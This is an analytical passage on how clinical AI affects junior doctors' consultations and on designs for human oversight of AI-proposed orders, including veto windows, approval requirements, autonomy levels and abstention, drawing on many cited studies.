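No published study appears to have counted how often juniors ask an AI instead of calling a senior or specialist. The nearest figures come from *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine* (Miwa, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026), a January 2025 survey of first- and second-year residents in Japan. Of the 2,850 residents analysed, 39% used generative AI to look things up in clinical work. Among these users, 67.9% said they relied on self-study instead of asking an attending physician (a fully qualified senior) when they had a question, compared with 57.5% of non-users.

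AI replacing consultation could explain the gap, but so could other things. More than half of the residents who did not use AI also preferred self-study, so the habit doesn't depend on the technology. Among AI users, 54% relied mainly on textbooks to work out possible diagnoses and only 13% relied mainly on AI. Residents who like to find things out for themselves may use more of every source. AI users were also more likely to say they examined patients thoroughly when they suspected an infection (78.7%, compared with 72.2% of non-users). Miwa and colleagues suggest that inquisitive people may be more likely to take up AI. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate this from the effects of using AI.

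Some American residents were using such tools regularly by mid-2025. In *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, Aronoff and Mueller (2026) found that 23 of the 39 residents who answered a survey at the University at Buffalo used OpenEvidence, an AI chatbot that draws on medical journals, at least weekly. Fewer than one in ten of the residents they contacted replied, so the result may not hold for the others. They asked about sources of information and not about calls to colleagues, so OpenEvidence may have replaced a website more often than a colleague.

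Outside medicine, AI also seems to change what helpers do. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), students with varying programming experience said they increasingly turned to AI instead of classmates. When they did ask a classmate, the helper often passed on an AI's output or told them to ask the AI themselves. A senior who did this on the phone would give the first-year doctor little she did not already have, and she would expect less from the next call.

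A hospital could measure the substitution fairly easily by introducing the software on one ward at a time, in random order, and comparing calls per patient and prescribing errors before and after.

### What a colleague can add

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case where people at the bedside corrected an AI-driven decision. Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's software flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start IV fluids, as the protocol required.

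Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. Hart pointed this out, but the charge nurse cited the alert and told him to go ahead anyway. He refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

The story rests largely on Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But the case shows that having a colleague nearby is not enough. The charge nurse, whom juniors often consult, sided with the software, and the physician got involved only by chance. A new nurse might not have recognized what the catheter meant, or might have given in when a superior repeated the instruction.

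A colleague can supply facts like the catheter. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, because records leave out things such as how patients answer questions and how they walk. But a senior at home can't see the patient either. One Australian trainee in general practice, quoted in *With a grain of salt?*, pointed out that the short summary a supervisor hears leaves out much of what the trainee has learned from seeing the patient regularly. So a senior on the phone depends on asking the right questions.

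A colleague may also know the junior's limits. A senior who has worked with the first-year doctor may remember that she has never given this drug to a patient with failing kidneys, and may hear in her voice that she is unsure. A dosing system normally lacks this information. AI can also hide the junior's limits from the senior. Arias (2026), an orthopaedic resident, admits that AI made it possible to sound knowledgeable without being so, and that this became obvious when an attending asked a couple of follow-up questions. A junior who reads a polished AI summary over the phone may be asked fewer of those questions, because the senior hears no hesitation.

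A call also informs the rest of the team. Afterwards, the senior knows that a patient with a clot has failing kidneys, and can warn the pharmacist or check on the patient in the morning. If the junior consults only an AI, nobody else knows there was a question. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026) make a similar point about families in *Rethinking Health Agents*. In their fictional case, a parent asks a chatbot for low-salt meals for a teenager with kidney disease, and the clinic never sees the advice. They argue that people caring for the same patient need to share the facts, an understanding of what the facts mean, and a view of what is likely to happen next. In the blood thinner case, these are the new kidney result, the knowledge that the drug will build up, and the risk of a bleed within days. The paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether private AI use weakens this shared awareness in hospital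 teams.

### The intensive-care simulation

The results of one simulation seem to favour AI over human colleagues. In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital. They worked in 45 teams of four, each treating a simulated patient with a life-threatening condition such as septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that adjusts breathing support automatically, and everyone had used it for at least six months.

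Observers recorded each time someone got information from the ventilator or a teammate. They then checked whether the next recorded event was a new hypothesis about the patient or an instance of speaking up, meaning someone contradicted what others were saying or doing. In the table, a score above 1.96 means the event followed more often than expected by chance, and a score below −1.96 means less often.

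| Source of information | Teams | Followed by a new hypothesis | Followed by speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ventilator | Higher-performing | 3.01 | 5.09 |
| AI ventilator | Lower-performing | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Teammate | Higher-performing | −2.68 | −2.06 |
| Teammate | Lower-performing | −3.03 | −1.92 |

Drawing on the AI was associated with more new ideas and more open disagreement, but only in the teams that treated the patient better. Drawing on a teammate was associated with fewer new ideas and less speaking up in both groups, though in the lower-performing teams the link with speaking up fell just short of statistical significance.

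The study was observational, so it can't show that the AI caused any of this. Good teams may make better use of a ventilator's readings, and both groups consulted it about equally often. Every team had the ventilator, so the study had no comparison group working without AI. Counting only the next event may also understate the effect of human conversation, since a question to a colleague often leads to an answer first and an idea later.

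The participants averaged nearly 12 years' experience, and their teammates were already in the room. None of them had to decide whether to wake a colleague, so the simulation provides little evidence about a first-year doctor alone with a language model.

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may feel more comfortable raising a concern when the information comes from a machine. A junior might find "the software has flagged his kidneys" easier to say to a senior than "I'm not sure about this dose". But they also warn that people could "hide behind the technology" and keep equally valid doubts of their own to themselves. The software hasn't flagged the blood thinner order, so any doubt about it would have to come from the doctor.

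### Lost learning from fewer consultations

A call tonight can also protect later patients. Once a senior has asked the first-year doctor for the latest kidney result, the first-year doctor will probably look for it herself next time. If she puts the chance of an error tonight at 20% and thinks only of tonight's patient, she will value the call at 0.2*b*. If the call also prevents one later wrong dose, it is worth 1.2*b*, six times as much. The senior also learns what this doctor doesn't yet know.

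Arias came to feel that AI was providing answers without the effort needed to retain knowledge, and now writes down an answer before opening a chatbot. Supervisors often demand the same effort. Some of the Australian trainees in *With a grain of salt?* felt rebuffed when a supervisor asked them to propose their own plan, but trainees also said that this built their confidence. An AI that supplies the plan immediately removes this practice, particularly if the junior treats its output as already verified, as Zhu and colleagues fear.

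So far there is little evidence that juniors learn less as a result. Miwa and colleagues found no signs of poorer bedside habits among residents who used AI, but they relied on the residents' own reports. In the Finnish trial by Gustafsson and colleagues, students who had used ChatGPT scored 84.4% on a quiz four weeks later, compared with 89.2% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But instructors gave every team feedback after every case. A junior who accepts the AI's answer without calling a colleague misses that feedback, so the trial could not show the effect of losing it.

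### Better questions, and places with nobody to ask

AI can also prompt a junior clinician to consult a senior one. Patri (2026), in *artificial intelligence in residency education and family medicine*, recalls a resident who used ChatGPT to answer a clinical question, then came to check whether the answer was right. She brought a specific answer for a senior to correct, which is often quicker for both than starting from nothing. This is a single anecdote from a teacher of family doctors, and it leaves out the residents who did not come to check.

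Patri also describes a shortage of teaching staff, especially in rural and underserved areas. Where no senior is available, the AI doesn't replace a call to one, so the fair comparison is with a junior working alone. Clinicians in primary care seem to value such help. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), all 36 users of a tool called AI Consult who answered a survey said that it improved the quality of care, and 75% said that it did so substantially. They also spent longer with patients to deal with the problems the tool raised, which doesn't suggest that they were merely clicking through. However, more than a third of the users did not reply, and clinicians' satisfaction is weak evidence that their decisions were right.

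Losing some calls also does little harm. Of 1,000 orders from the dosing software in the earlier example, about 50 are for patients with falling kidney function, and 25 of those are wrong. The other 950 include 19 wrong orders. A doctor who called about every order would find 44 errors in 1,000 calls, or one in about every 23. If she called only about the patients with falling kidney function, she would find 25 errors in 50 calls, and the senior would probably be much more patient with her. But she has to notice the kidney result to choose those 50. If she instead calls only when she feels unsure, a confident-looking order may stop her calling about either group.

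## How a veto window works and how it fails

Suppose the first-year doctor sees nothing odd in the blood thinner order and calls nobody. Whether the patient gets the full dose depends on how the hospital set up the software. With a veto window, the AI proposes the order at 1:00 a.m. and sends a notice to her phone, which starts a countdown of, say, 30 minutes. If she objects before 1:30, the order lapses. If she doesn't, it becomes active, and the ward nurse finds it on the same list as the orders doctors have written. The nurse might still question the dose, but may reasonably assume a doctor has agreed to it.

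Approval before action starts with the same proposal and notice but has no countdown, so the order simply waits.

Software can't detect whether a doctor who hasn't responded to an order agrees, is undecided or is busy with an emergency, so the hospital has to decide in advance how to treat silence. A veto window treats it as consent and lets the order go ahead unless the doctor objects in time, whereas an approval requirement holds the order until the doctor approves it.

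| What the doctor does | Approval before action | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens the notice | The order waits | The order takes effect |
| Opens it and believes the dose | She confirms, and the order takes effect | The order takes effect |
| Spots the error after 40 minutes | The order is still waiting, and she can refuse it | The order took effect ten minutes ago |
| Spots the error after 10 minutes and objects | The order stops | The order stops |

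The two arrangements lead to different outcomes only if she misses the notice or runs out of time. If she reads the order and believes it, the patient gets the wrong dose under both.

### The survey of Chinese physicians

The order screen that Zhang and colleagues propose has "Submit" and "Void" buttons but no timer. If the physician clicks neither, the prescription stays unsent.

The physicians they surveyed also had in mind a system that needs a physician's approval. According to the survey's protocol, *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), each respondent first watched a short video explaining "AI prescription". In the video, the system carries out the prescription automatically if the physician has first judged it safe, reasonable and economical.

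About two-thirds of survey respondents put their own autonomy above an AI's effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues infer that most physicians prefer "conditional autonomy", where the AI drafts and the physician decides, to an AI that prescribes alone. The inference is reasonable, but the survey did not ask about a veto window, which lies between those two. Under a veto window, the physician can still object to a prescription, but it goes ahead without their approval if they don't.

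The survey also asked where drug-prescribing AI should start. About 74% of the 2,708 physicians chose situations with standard treatment guidelines, 55% chose decisions about continuing a current prescription, and 44% chose decisions with many variables to weigh. Only 24% chose situations where relying on humans alone might cause a critical delay, though preventing such delays is the main reason for a veto window. Only 11% chose staff shortages, although hospitals are often short of staff at night. The question was about where to start, so physicians who didn't choose critical delays did not necessarily oppose using AI in emergencies.

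The sample probably leans towards AI enthusiasts. Hospital managers invited the participants, 23% of whom either did not finish or gave answers too poor to use. Zhang and colleagues think these people may have been less keen on AI.

Chen and Gale, who both worked on the survey, argue in *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology* (2026) that only skilled physicians can safely use the most sophisticated AI, because someone has to be competent to judge its recommendations. They cite their own trial, in which an AI tracked more than 140 changing variables in transplant patients. The physicians were transplant experts, and most let the AI prescribe, although they were free to change or decline the prescription. If Chen and Gale are right, a first-year doctor who clicks to approve a prescription protects the patient much less than those experts did, and one who simply doesn't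 object within the veto window provides even less protection.

### Four steps to a successful veto

To stop a wrong order during a veto window, a doctor has to see the notice, check the patient's case, spot the error and object in time. The probabilities below are illustrative. Each is the chance that the doctor completes a step after completing the earlier ones, so multiplying them gives the chance of completing all four.

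| Step | Novice | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| See the notice | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Check the case | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Spot the error | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Object in time | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10.8% | 41% |

The novice stops only about one wrong order in nine, although none of her figures is terrible on its own. Out of 1,000 wrong orders, she never sees 100 and sees another 450 without checking the case. She checks the other 450 but finds nothing wrong with 270 of them. She recognizes the remaining 180 as errors and objects to 108 in time. The senior recognizes 432 errors and stops about 410. The senior's largest loss comes from the 360 orders seen but not checked, since experience is of little use in catching errors when a doctor doesn't check the case.

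Some of these figures have a rough basis in hospital records. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53,639 urgent laboratory results that a large Chinese hospital sent to its staff in 2023. Staff had to acknowledge each result on the computer, and did so within 15 minutes for 94.6% of results overall and 90.5% in the emergency department. A 0.9 chance of seeing the notice is therefore realistic for a busy department with a short window.

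*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* traced whether primary care physicians checked the patient's record after opening 616 alerts. They went straight to the record after 34% of them. The figure was 55% for alerts that recommended a medication, though there were only 31 of those. Otherwise, the alert typically stayed on the screen for 15 seconds. These alerts did not interrupt the physicians' work. The countdown in a veto window might make people check more often, or just click faster.

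The novice's 0.4 chance of spotting the error may be too high, since the junior anaesthetists tested by Yang and colleagues noticed only about a third of the wrong doses planted in the AI's advice. The figures for objecting in time are guesses. A novice would probably be slower because she has more to look up, and she may want to ring someone before overruling the hospital's system. If the senior takes 20 minutes to ring back, the window may have closed. A junior can therefore lose her chance to object by consulting a colleague, whereas if the order needed approval, it would wait for the call.

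A longer window or a louder notice would be of limited help. If the novice saw every notice, she would stop 12% of wrong orders. If she also had unlimited time, she would stop 20%. The other 80% would go through because she would not check the case or would not recognize the error.

### The same wrong orders under approval

Suppose the same novice has to approve each order before it takes effect. Of 1,000 wrong orders, she leaves 100 unopened, and these do not take effect. She objects to 108 of the 900 she opens, as before, and confirms the other 792. So 79.2% of wrong orders go through, compared with 89.2% under the veto window.

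This assumes that she confirms even the 72 orders in which she recognized an error but did not object in time, perhaps because she lost her nerve. If she was only short of time, requiring her approval would stop those orders too, and 72% of wrong orders would go through.

The ten-percentage-point gap comes entirely from orders that nobody has opened or corrected. If she opens all 100 at the end of her shift and judges them as she judged the rest, she will confirm 88, and 88% of all orders will go through. Approval helps mainly by delaying orders, during which time a pharmacist might review them or the day team might notice the kidney result.

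An experiment with practising physicians suggests that people approve many wrong drafts even without a countdown. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four, yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy. In the model's terms, they checked and spotted about a third of the errors, between the novice's 20% and the senior's 48%.

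Approval also delays correct orders. Of 1,000 orders from the dosing software in the earlier example, 44 are wrong and 956 are right. If staff leave a tenth unopened, about four wrong orders and 96 right ones wait, or roughly 22 right orders for each wrong one. Approval is therefore better only if a wrong order does more than 22 times as much harm as a delay.

The balance is different for the night-shift patient. The software is wrong for half of patients with falling kidney function, so requiring approval delays only one correct order for each wrong one it holds. A veto window would be safer only if a few hours without the drug were more dangerous than an accumulating overdose. But the hospital could apply a separate rule to such patients only if the software or a member of staff had noticed the evening's kidney result.

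### How defaults work on clinicians

A veto window makes the AI's proposal the default, so it takes effect unless someone opts out. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of how this affects clinicians. The trial took place in 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm identified patients with advanced cancer who might benefit from palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and support patients and families. In seven clinics, chosen at random, clinicians received a message about each of these patients and had 48 hours to opt out. If they did not, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit. In the other eight clinics, clinicians had to start any referral themselves.

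Clinicians opted out for only 31 of 296 patients. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in the clinics with the default had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% in the others. Among patients who died during the study, 6.5% in the default group had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other group. Treatment that late often burdens patients and helps them little, so the default may well have spared some of them that burden. It did not measurably improve patients' reported quality of life.

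The trial is a good argument for defaults where the proposed action is safe and clinicians tend to put it off, but a much weaker one for a veto window for drugs. Research staff checked each patient's record before the message went out, which had already removed many of the algorithm's mistakes. Patients could also refuse, and 99 of the 265 whose clinicians had not opted out did not agree to a visit, about three times the number of referrals that clinicians blocked. A patient asleep on a ward at 1:30 a.m. has no such chance to refuse a blood thinner.

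It is also hard to tell what the clinicians' silence meant, because the referral would have gone ahead whether a clinician agreed with it or never read the message. When clinicians opted patients out, the reason they gave most often was that the symptoms were not severe enough. But these patients did not differ meaningfully from the rest in their recorded characteristics, so the clinicians seem to have objected on grounds that the record did not capture.

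Clinicians who opted out had to say why. This may discourage careless objections, but a junior with only a hunch about a dose would probably find it easier to say nothing. The trial did not test requiring approval instead, and a ready-to-send referral that needed one click might have achieved much of the same increase.

### Consent and exception in aviation

Aviation researchers have studied the same choice under other names. In management by consent, the automation can't act until the human agrees. A veto window is a form of management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the human steps in.

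*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent to automation that acts unless they veto it. They most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards the veto when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was not critical. Letting automation handle unimportant tasks is sensible, but a pilot who is too busy to give consent is probably also too busy to notice that something needs a veto. Automation had already surprised 78% of these pilots.

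Objecting at the right moment is difficult even for experts with plenty of time. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through incidents in a planned air traffic system. Aircraft would choose their own routes, and controllers would step in only when needed. In one incident, an aircraft near two crossing streams of traffic had just started to climb when it lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude.

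One controller wanted to control all the incoming aircraft at once, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Then they considered controlling only the nearest aircraft, which might have made matters worse by mixing controlled and uncontrolled traffic. A general warning seemed pointless because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one of them asked whether they had to do anything at all. The controllers averaged nearly 14 years' experience, and the researchers had set no hard time limit.

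Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, but waiting for evidence may leave no time to act. The first-year doctor faces a similar bind. At 1:05 she may have only a vague feeling that the dose is high for this patient. By 1:25 she may have found the kidney result, but she has five minutes left and a patient in another ward who needs her. Her position is easier in one respect because she can stop a single order without disturbing anyone else's treatment. An early objection should therefore cause little trouble, provided that her seniors don't treat it as an accusation against the system.

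They also suspect that people may not get better at this with practice. After a near miss, controllers are likely to step in earlier, but then they can't see whether they needed to, so they may drift back to waiting. A junior who stops a dose likewise doesn't see what it would have done. Unless someone goes through the case with her, she can't tell whether the veto was necessary.

### Workload, shift changes and shared responsibility

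Suppose ten orders reach the first-year doctor at about the same time, each with a 30-minute veto window, and a proper check takes five minutes. She can check six before the windows close. The other four patients then get treatment that nobody has checked, whereas they would have waited for treatment if each order needed her approval.

In the hospital records analysed by He and colleagues, response to urgent results varied widely by setting. Staff failed to acknowledge a result within 15 minutes in 9.5% of cases in the emergency department and 7.0% in intensive care, but in only 0.9% on the respiratory ward. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that staff dealt with the result. Half came within 35 seconds, and the researchers had no consistent data on what staff did next.

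A veto window can fail during a shift change even if both doctors are careful. If the night doctor receives a notice with a 30-minute window at 7:50 a.m. and hands over at 8:00, she will have gone home when the window closes at 8:20, and her replacement will still be meeting the patients. She may not mention the order at handover, because it isn't active yet and she hasn't decided anything about it. If the order required approval instead, it would still be waiting for the day doctor. A hospital could pause every countdown during handover, but that would delay the orders.

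Sending the notice to both doctors may make it more likely to be missed. Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about outpatients' seriously abnormal scans at a US veterans' hospital (*Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, 2009). After two weeks, nobody had opened 18.1% of them. When the system alerted two clinicians instead of one, the odds that neither would open the alert were about twice as high, and so were the odds that the patient would have no timely follow-up. Singh and colleagues suggest that each clinician may have assumed the other would act. When the researchers rang about patients without follow-up, seven clinicians volunteered that follow-up was someone else's job.

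The odds that an alert went unopened were also 5.6 times higher when a trainee had ordered the scan than when a fully qualified physician had. That figure somewhat overstates the danger, because trainees sometimes read the scan report without opening the alert, and in other cases a colleague dealt with it. Even among opened alerts, 7.3% still had no follow-up after four weeks, compared with 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 92 patients without timely follow-up, 11 turned out to have a new cancer.

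He and colleagues recommend making clear who is accountable for each urgent result and having a procedure for passing on results that nobody acknowledges. For a veto window, the hospital would have to name one doctor for each notice and decide what happens if that doctor doesn't respond. The safest option is to start the countdown only when the doctor opens the notice. Unseen orders would then stay inactive, and the share of wrong orders that go through would fall to 79.2%, the same as under approval. But unseen correct orders would also wait, so the hospital would lose much of the speed it wanted from a veto window.

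### When delay does more harm

The best argument for a veto window is that waiting for an answer is sometimes too dangerous. Suppose a wrong order does ten times as much harm as a delayed correct one. Among 1,000 orders from the dosing software, requiring approval would prevent 44 units of harm by holding about four unopened wrong orders, but it would cause 96 by delaying correct ones. A veto window would therefore be safer overall. Cautious hospitals could easily overlook this, because late doses often aren't investigated the way overdoses are.

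The wearable defibrillator, a vest for people at risk of a fatal heart rhythm, uses a veto window. When it detects such a rhythm, it vibrates, sounds a siren and plays a spoken warning to bystanders. It can deliver a shock as early as 30 seconds after detection unless the wearer presses a button. It doesn't wait for the wearer's approval, because the people who most need the shock are unconscious.

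*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) analysed 10,653 alarms among 456 Swiss patients. Only about 1% came from a confirmed dangerous rhythm. Most alarms ended quickly. Nearly 2,900 false detections lasted at least 30 seconds, long enough for a shock, but none led to one. Wearers also held off the shock during most genuine episodes because they were still conscious. The vests delivered 17 shocks, all for genuine episodes.

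Other studies found some failures. *Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* followed 781 European patients; ten received appropriate shocks and two received unnecessary ones. According to *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring*, the VEST trial recorded 20 appropriate shocks and nine inappropriate ones. The trial found no significant reduction in deaths from abnormal rhythms, possibly because many patients did not wear the vest enough. A fast veto window can therefore work mostly as intended without clearly saving lives.

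The vest's veto window works because a conscious wearer has every reason to press the button, so someone who doesn't press it has probably collapsed and needs the shock. The first-year doctor's silence doesn't show whether the patient needs a full dose, and she won't feel the effects if she fails to object. There is also usually time to ring her about an unopened order for a leg clot, but there is no time to ring a vest wearer in the 30 seconds before a shock.

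## Reducing what the AI may do on its own

A hospital that distrusts the veto window can keep its dosing software but lower its level of autonomy. It can remove the countdown, stop the software from filling in the order, or, at the lowest level, have it display only facts. The software's calculations stay the same at every level.

The AI's level of autonomy can depend on the user's experience, the risk and reversibility of the action, or the AI's confidence in the particular case. A single level for the whole hospital would let the AI do as much on its own with a blood thinner as with a skin cream.

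### Three settings for the night-shift order

| What the level depends on | Example of a rule | The blood thinner on the night shift |
|---|---|---|
| The user's experience | Doctors new to a drug see information only | The screen shows both kidney results, and the first-year doctor chooses the dose |
| Risk and reversibility | The software may order blood tests by itself, but blood thinners need approval | The software orders a repeat kidney test, and the full-dose order waits for the doctor |
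| The AI's confidence | The software gives no dose if its confidence is below 91% | The software withholds the dose if it has read the evening's result, and otherwise proposes the full dose |

The rule based on experience removes the exact figure that made the wrong dose look settled. In the earlier example, the first-year doctor put the chance of an error at 20% when she chose the dose on her own, and that was enough for her to ring the senior. The rule does not help a doctor who overlooks the fall in kidney function and feels sure of the full dose.

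The risk-based rule applies to everyone, so the hospital doesn't have to judge who is competent. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, but nobody can take back an injected dose, and although some blood thinners have antidotes, the patient may bleed before getting one. The order still goes through if the doctor approves it without seeing the problem, though the repeat test gives her another chance to see it.

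The rule based on confidence needs a threshold, and the threshold should depend on risk. Let *q* be the AI's confidence that an order is right, and suppose a wrong order does *H* times as much harm as delaying a right one. If a reviewer would stop every wrong order, holding the order prevents an expected harm of (1 − *q*) × *H* and causes an expected harm of *q*. Holding is therefore better when:

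*q* < *H* / (*H* + 1)

If a wrong order does ten times as much harm as a delay, the hospital should hold orders when the AI's confidence is below 91% (10/11). If a wrong order does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold rises to 99%.

But reviewers do not stop every wrong order. If they stop a share *r*, the threshold becomes *rH* / (*rH* + 1). The novice in the earlier veto example would stop 20% of wrong orders even with unlimited time, and the senior 48%. With *H* at ten, the threshold falls to 67% for the novice and 83% for the senior. Holding an order is worth less when the reviewer can't spot the error, so a hospital gains little by sending its doubtful orders to a first-year doctor.

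Calibrated confidence also may not identify the orders most likely to be wrong. The dosing software in the earlier example is right for 95.6% of patients. If it reported 95.6% confidence for every patient, its confidence would match its overall record exactly, and a threshold of 91% would hold no orders. If it reported 98% for patients with stable kidneys and 50% for those with falling kidney function, the same threshold would hold 50 of 1,000 orders, including 25 of the 44 wrong ones. But software that relies on the admission result instead of the evening's result will classify the night-shift patient as stable and report 98%.

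### When the AI withholds its answer

Designers of AI systems that can withhold a recommendation often assume that, when this happens, clinicians will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

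The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six cases, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for each condition, whether right or wrong. The remaining 134 used a version that replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The results below are for the conditions where the AI's score was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | AI abstained |
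|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention by the AI prevented almost all the unnecessary treatment that wrong advice had caused, but none of the missed treatment. Clinicians missed more needed treatments after an abstention than with no AI at all. Their overall accuracy was also seven points lower than without AI, although that difference was not statistically significant.

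Some clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition. They had all ticked a box beforehand to confirm that it did not mean this, but that is weak evidence that they understood. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions the AI did score came to mind more easily. Similarly, in the blood thinner case, if the software proposed a drug and a timing but abstained on the kidney adjustment, the doctor might conclude that no adjustment was necessary. Withholding the whole order could avoid this. In an earlier experiment on a wildlife task, where the AI revealed either everything or nothing, abstention did reduce the harm of wrong advice.

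A working system would probably do worse than the one in the experiment. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so they withheld every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores they withheld were right. A hospital's software has to estimate which of its scores are wrong, so it will show some wrong scores and hide more of the correct ones.

Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained than when they had no AI (1.27 compared with 1.17 on a four-point scale). A junior clinician who finds a case harder may be more willing to call a senior colleague, but the experiment did not measure whether clinicians wanted help.

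### One recommendation, several options or only the facts

Showing doctors several options might be an easy way to keep them thinking. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of AI advice in a study of 228 US critical care physicians. Each physician treated four to six complicated sepsis cases, choosing among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis specialists had rated every combination in advance. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of advice and withheld it in one case to see how physicians did unaided.

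| Form of advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice differed significantly from no advice. The only significant difference was between the single recommendation and the options to avoid. So the more restrained forms did not protect physicians from a mediocre AI, although the researchers had expected them to.

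The single recommendation was often poor, but many physicians improved on it. They tended to replace a poor recommendation with a neighbouring treatment, for example keeping the suggested amount of fluid but changing the blood pressure drug. A few wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me". Physicians who saw several options complained of confusion more often. They chose one of the listed treatments 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians, and were about as likely to do so when the list was bad.

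Physicians also over-relied on the single recommendation. Those who saw it chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those without advice, and the increase did not clearly depend on whether the recommendation was good. Most participants were experienced academic specialists. Improving a poor recommendation requires knowing which part to change. The first-year doctor would have to know that the kidneys matter before she could lower the dose. The experiment supports giving specialists a single recommendation, but it provides little evidence about novices.

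The AI can be restricted further, so that it only organizes the facts and gives no recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 simulated cases of severely injured children, based on real cases. The 35 participants, 16 of them surgical residents, listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and then had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI. In others, an AI display summarized the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also showed a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

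With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, an increase that could be due to chance. The two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

The details also leave room for doubt. In about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, participants answered before it appeared. When they waited, correct recommendations led to 15 changes from a wrong answer to the right one, and incorrect recommendations led to only two changes to a wrong answer. Most participants had therefore made up their minds first and used the recommendation as a check. A first-year doctor who opens a completed order hasn't made up her mind, so she is more likely to accept a wrong dose than they were to accept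 a wrong recommendation.

One surgical resident said that in a real emergency "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says", because a junior would assume that its developers had trained it to the best standard. Another resident thought disagreeing would be hard but possible, since doctors already learn to question test results. The first resident considered summaries fairly objective, which would make them a good choice for juniors, but a third pointed out that a summary can emphasize the wrong finding. For example, a screen that showed the admission kidney result in large type but left the evening's result in a list would mislead the night doctor, even without recommending anything.

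### A system that takes the history and leaves advice to a physician

A hospital can also set different levels of autonomy for different parts of the same job. Google's g-AMIE interviews patients by text and may ask any question, but it must not give them a diagnosis or a treatment plan. A second program checks each reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the interview, the system drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation, edit both drafts, and either send the message or arrange a follow-up.

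*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested g-AMIE with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants took histories under the same restrictions. Independent physicians found no individual medical advice in 90% of g-AMIE's conversations. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the other group. Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

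The overseeing physicians' reviews added little. The physicians accepted the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of g-AMIE's scenarios. Their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% where they made it worse. Independent physicians judged the overseers' decisions appropriate in only half of the scenarios. In the other half, the usual problem was that the overseer had not edited the notes properly.

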